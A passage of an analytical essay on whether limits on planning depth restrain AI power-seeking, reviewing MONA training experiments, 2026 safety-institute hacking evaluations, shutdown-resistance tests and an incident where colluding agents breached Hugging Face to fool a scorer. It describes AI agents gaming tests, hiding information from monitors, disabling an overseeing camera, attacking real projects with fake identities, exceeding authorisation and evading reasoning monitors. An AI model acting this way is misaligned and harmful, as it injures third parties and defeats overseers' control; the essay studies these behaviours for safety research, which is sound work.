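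Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass them. With MONA, it scored lower in training, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

In the loan task, the same model had to rewrite a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide whether to accept it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the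 applicant was English than when the applicant was Welsh. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and scored about as well as it could have without knowing the nationality.

The remaining task, Camera Dropbox, is the most relevant to the effect of depth. A simulated agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn the reward twice. This resembles avoiding shutdown, because the agent disables the camera that would have ended the episode.

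Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of steps over which the agent optimised. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent put one box in the hole and stopped. As the horizon grew, it became more likely to block the camera. When they added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but at some intermediate horizons it still did the task well without cheating.

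These results fit the prediction from search, since the agent tampered with the camera only when it optimised far enough ahead to benefit. They also show that an agent can do useful work without optimising that far ahead. The researchers varied a true cut-off, whereas Harris and simonsdsuo varied γ. The comparison isn't quite clean, though, because the approval applies to the end of the window, so lengthening the window also changes what the agent is maximising.

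MONA reduces performance because an agent trained this way won't discover good strategies that its overseer can't understand. The researchers give the example of a move by AlphaGo in 2016 that looked like a mistake to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could monitor and correct those systems in other ways.

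It also doesn't prevent gains that take a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, and an agent could keep a login credential if doing so earned an immediate reward. The approval must also come from a prediction rather than from observed results. When the researchers based approval on the later decisions of a frozen copy of the loan model, the agent learned to signal nationality again.

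MONA limits which behaviour training reinforces, but not how far ahead the trained agent can think. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might still pursue a long plan for other reasons, such as a character it learned before reinforcement learning. An overseer who approves too readily of collecting resources could also teach the agent to collect them. If the overseer approves when the robot takes the ladder in case it is needed, the robot will learn to take it everywhere, even though training optimizes only one step ahead.

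### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary an agent's search depth or reasoning budget, keep its goal fixed, and count how often it seeks power. *HaM-World*, from 2026, has the right kind of control. It changed a trained agent's planning horizon but kept its weights fixed, so neither its goal nor its habits could change. However, it measured only task performance.

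A similar experiment on power-seeking could use something like the ladder. As in the proposed test for habits, the experimenters would make it useless in some trials. They would also need to know how many steps away its benefit lies and report results separately for each distance, because averaging could hide a jump.

This test is harder to run on a language model by letting it reason for longer. Longer reasoning might extend the model's lookahead, but it might also help the model detect that its instructions forbid taking the resource or that it is being tested. Any of these could change how often the model takes the resource, so reasoning length is not a clean measure of lookahead depth.

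## What do language-model agents show?

Without an experiment that changes only a model's planning budget, the closest substitute is to give models of different ability the same opportunity to gain a resource and see which ones take it. Several evaluators did this in 2026, mostly in hacking tests, where the resource is access to other people's systems.

### Attacks that nobody requested

On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a simulation of this kind. The model's security task covered only certain systems. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts and let it continue. One option was to leave the permitted systems and mount a supply-chain attack, which means getting harmful code into software that other people will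 install.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this activity, and no live system was involved.

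The newest model took control of something useful most often. This seems at first to fit the view that computational limits hold power-seeking back, because a limited agent would ignore a resource until it could search far enough ahead to find the benefit.

But a model completes an attack only if it both attempts one and succeeds. If Sol and Astra each attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and Sol succeeded in about 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%, they would produce the rates that AISI found with no difference in their tendency to attack.

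AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities more often overall than the older models, which suggests that it tried more often. But this may be because Astra was better at thinking of the option, not because it had a stronger preference for the outcome.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The older models never asked. Asking could be a trained habit, but it suggests that Astra had recognised that the attack might need approval.

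AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks, so unclear instructions can't explain all of its behaviour. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed signs that the environment was simulated. It could then have behaved better because it suspected a test, or worse because it thought nobody would be hurt.

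### More able or more willing?

When an evaluator tells a model to attack, the test measures the model's ability to attack but not its inclination to do so. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular gave Sol and Astra the same tasks. On attacks with several stages, the average success rate was 27% for Sol and 59% for Astra. On another set of tasks, it rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra at the easy level, from 15% to 30% at medium and from 17% to 39% at hard. Neither model solved any task at the highest level.

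Astra was therefore between 2 and 4.5 times as successful as Sol, depending on the task. In AISI's simulation, Astra completed 4.6 times as many unrequested attacks as Sol. Astra's greater ability could explain much, perhaps nearly all, of that gap.

A later AISI test showed a larger difference in ability. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI told each model to gain administrative control of part of the network and gave it no other guidance. Sol never succeeded, while Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12.

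Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives evidence on whether bounded agents can find long plans. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, combined what they had learned about different systems and built their own tools. They learned something from each experiment about where to look next, so they didn't have to compute the whole route before starting. This is much closer to a search with subgoals than to a blind search through 10²⁰ sequences.

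The conditions favoured the models, though. No security team was watching for intruders, AISI had turned off some of the usual protections, and a configuration mistake gave the models better initial access than intended. The result shows that a model can work out a long route to power over a small network when nobody responds, but not that it would seek that power without an instruction or could take control from people who resist.

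OpenAI's own tests of inclination point in the opposite direction from AISI's. One test gave models hard or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the targets they had permission to attack. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, Sol exceeded its authorisation in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A score of zero does not rule out rare failures. Zero in 100 trials, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

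OpenAI also ran both models on 54,218 simulated coding tasks. Astra triggered 34 of the more serious warnings (about 6 per 10,000 tasks), and Sol triggered 73 (about 13 per 10,000). However, Astra triggered more warnings for searching for login credentials, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, so a model that misbehaves less overall can still look for access more often.

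| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an unrequested attack (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Exceeded its authorisation on hard or impossible tasks (OpenAI) | 48% | 0% |
| Serious warnings in 54,218 coding tasks (OpenAI) | 73 | 34 |
| Succeeded at assigned attacks with several stages (Irregular) | 27% | 59% |
| Took control of the Zero Energy network when told to (AISI) | never | 11 of 11 |

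The results may differ because Astra learned restraint that covers only some situations, such as a habit of leaving certain resources alone. OpenAI used lessons from an incident in July to design its test of hard or impossible tasks, so similar lessons may have shaped Astra's training. AISI's simulation could then have presented a temptation that this training didn't cover. But other differences between the tests, such as the summary of failed attempts that AISI supplied, could also explain the results.

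OpenAI attributes Astra's better conduct to changes throughout its training, from the data in the first stage to the grading in reinforcement learning. Astra therefore differs from Sol in what it learned to value as well as in ability, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of computation.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of Astra's class could evade the company's monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where the company told them to try. If a model can evade monitoring, fewer warnings don't necessarily mean fewer attempts to gain power.

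Comparisons across more models don't show a steady rise either. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
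| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The GPT-5.4 figure represents 67 of 475 runs, so its margin of error is about three percentage points. If the other samples were similar in size, the differences between the OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. Some of the cheating consisted of shortcuts and workarounds that gave a model no lasting access to anything, so it is only loosely related to power-seeking.

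### Refusing to be switched off

Avoiding shutdown should require less ability than a supply-chain attack, so differences in skill ought to matter less. In 2025, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, tested whether models would resist shutdown. The models worked through a series of questions. Partway through, the researchers told them that asking for the next question would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions.

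*Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates three claims that people might base on such evidence: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will too without substantial intervention, and that some future systems will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. It questions whether the evidence supports the third claim, and suggests that most of the results for twelve of the models could count against widespread resistance.

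Another difficulty is that a model partway through a series of questions has an ordinary reason to continue. It might answer the next question because it plans to finish the task, has a habit of finishing tasks, or prefers to stay on. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by making the remaining questions worthless and seeing whether the model still avoided the shutdown script. Even a preference for staying on would not be an attempt to seize power.

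### When evidence of harm changes nothing

In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing took unauthorised action against real targets, although their task was to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. AISI found 19 linked cases of agents going beyond the test, spread over 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to approved organisations, was responsible for 17 cases, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). Sol was responsible for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%).

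In the most serious case, Mythos 5 failed to get into the network and turned to a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted harmful code and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the attempt failed.

The set-up makes it hard to interpret this behaviour as a settled inclination. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and nobody had explicitly told them what they could and couldn't use it for, as OpenAI noted in its account. Simon Willison, a programmer and commentator, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and the missing classifiers.

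In follow-up experiments, AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. The rate of attacks didn't fall. When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether proceeding would be harmful, it often agreed that it would and then proceeded, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

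Confusion about the target can't fully explain this, because the model had the correct information. AISI calls the behaviour motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but never made the opposite mistake. It also reasoned this way more often than less capable Anthropic models did. More capable reasoning often produced a reason to continue here, though it could have helped the model recognise that it should stop.

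A devaluation test needs to change whether the attack would help with the task, and the edited summaries didn't clearly do that. They mainly changed what the attack would do to somebody else. An agent that plans only for the task would ignore that harm, and so would an agent acting from habit. If the person had no connection to the evaluation, attacking their project should have looked less useful, and a careful planner might have stopped. But the simulated network could still have used software from that project. A cleaner test would tell the model that the attack couldn't lead to the protected information.

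Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Starting from the same point removes some differences in ability, because no model had to get that far by itself. The percentages aren't general attack rates, because the researchers chose a point at which Mythos 5 had gone on to attack. The other models were also continuing work they hadn't begun.

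In four other incidents in 2026, Claude models broke into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had in fact given them access. According to Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*, Claude searched for similar cases in 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Because they had received false information, these cases are weak evidence of whether the models would knowingly attack real people.

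### Why the Hugging Face agents wanted access

The July incident that informed OpenAI's later test was much larger. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible to solve honestly because the flaw gave the agent no way to reach the string, so selecting for success on them would leave only dishonest plans.

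OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined more than 70,000 of the messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

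Their chronology shows how the agents came to want access to Hugging Face:

- On 8 July, agents set up the main message board. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the secret strings without solving the tasks.
- They believed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained a string, so they began looking for ways to fool it.
- On 10 July, an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face. The agents hoped that records stored there would reveal how the scorer worked.
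- On 11 July, they gained control of some of the company's servers, and hundreds of agents moved over from other projects.
- Early on 12 July, many of the runs stopped at the same moment. The company locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

The scorer made no such check, so an agent could have submitted its string on the first day and received full marks. The agents had inferred the check from the paper describing the benchmark, and they spent days gathering access to get around it.

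This is unusually direct evidence that a limitation can strengthen modest power-seeking. Agents with accurate beliefs about the scorer would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face. However, the limitation was a false belief, not a short lookahead. Less capable agents with the same belief might have failed to find or exploit the credentials, so high ability and poor information both contributed.

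Some evidence suggests that the access served a plan. The agents reasoned about why they wanted it, and they divided up the work. One coordinator, which called itself PHASEONE[big], gave out hundreds of assignments. Investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which an agent that takes only immediate gains wouldn't do. The sacrifice was often small, though, because recruiters looked for agents that had little of their budget left.

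No agent seems to have started with a complete plan for breaking into the company. The attack grew as each discovery led to another step. This was partly a greedy strategy of the kind Barak and Edelman had in mind, carried out by hundreds of agents that shared their results. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably have missed, even if it had run for a very long time. A limit on one agent's planning budget may therefore be a poor guide to what many agents can find together.

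Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' aim was narrow, mainly to understand the scorer and not to steal answers or hold on to the servers. PHASEONE[big] also pursued the possibility that Hugging Face's systems controlled the programs it had to break into, but it seemed to drop the idea when other agents found no sign of a connection.

That is close to a natural devaluation test. An agent that wanted access for its own sake should have continued after the access proved useless. Activity fell, but the timing makes the cause unclear. All the main coordinators of the attack stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something external ended their runs. The transcript of PHASEONE[big] also ends soon after its interest faded, so it may just have run out of budget.

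Habit may explain why so many agents joined. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board took part, mostly soon after the attack began. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Training could have reinforced cooperation, a search for access, or both, but the investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose. The forum edition, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, reports that one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

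Taking over a company's servers is a much larger gain than keeping one password, but it wasn't a power grab, because the agents wanted the servers for information they might contain about a test. The investigation also didn't cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their account. The investigators say that, except where noted, no removal mattered to their conclusions. A reader of the forum edition objected to these terms and called for accident investigators with full access and editorial independence.

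### Do long tasks make failures less coherent?

A power grab would require an agent to pursue the same aim through many steps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They gave a model the same task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split its error into two parts:

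error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. Suppose a coding agent passes a software test in 60% of attempts, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0. Its squared bias is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which add up to a total error of 0.4, so its incoherence is 0.24 / 0.4 = 60%. An agent that failed every time would have an incoherence of zero.

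Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions the models reasoned about for longer. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer half was much more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

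Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, networks of different sizes learned to imitate a simple program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, so they seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

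Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If that is right, it supports the view that elaborate power grabs will be rare.

But a model that reasons for unusually long on a question may already have made a mistake, so answer length shouldn't be treated as a planning budget. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger reasoning budgets, performance improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This is closer to giving an agent more computation, and it suggests that more computation reduces incoherence, although the effect was much smaller than the difference between long and short answers.

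Rare failures also count as incoherent under this measure. With one test that an agent either passes or fails, the incoherence equals the pass rate, p, because p(1 − p) divided by (1 − p) is p. An agent that carried out a well-planned power grab in one run out of 1,000 would score 99.9%. The score measures whether a failure repeats from run to run, and an agent can be consistent throughout the run that fails.

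We can apply the same calculation to the attacks, counting a run without an attack as a pass. Incoherence is then about 94% for Sol and about 71% for Astra in AISI's simulation, but only 17% for Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays, so the attack from that starting point was mostly a consistent error. These figures contain no information beyond the attack rates, but they show that a more capable model's failures can be less incoherent on a task where failure matters.

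None of the tasks in *The Hot Mess of AI* offered a model money, access or a way to avoid shutdown. Hägele and colleagues also believe that their tasks had well-specified goals. They worry that when developers train models on a badly specified objective, consistent errors would come to make up most of the errors as models improve. An agent that learns to satisfy a scorer instead of doing the task would be making this kind of consistent error.

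Variance builds up over a long task unless something corrects it. When the researchers averaged the results of several attempts by o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts. They point out that this is usually impractical for an agent acting in the world, which can't return to an earlier state to try again. Computer systems often do allow retries, which may help explain how GPT-6.2 Astra could work on Zero Energy for 15 hours and still succeed in every run. The Hugging Face agents also corrected errors by reproducing one another's discoveries before building on them. People resisting a power grab would allow an agent far fewer retries.
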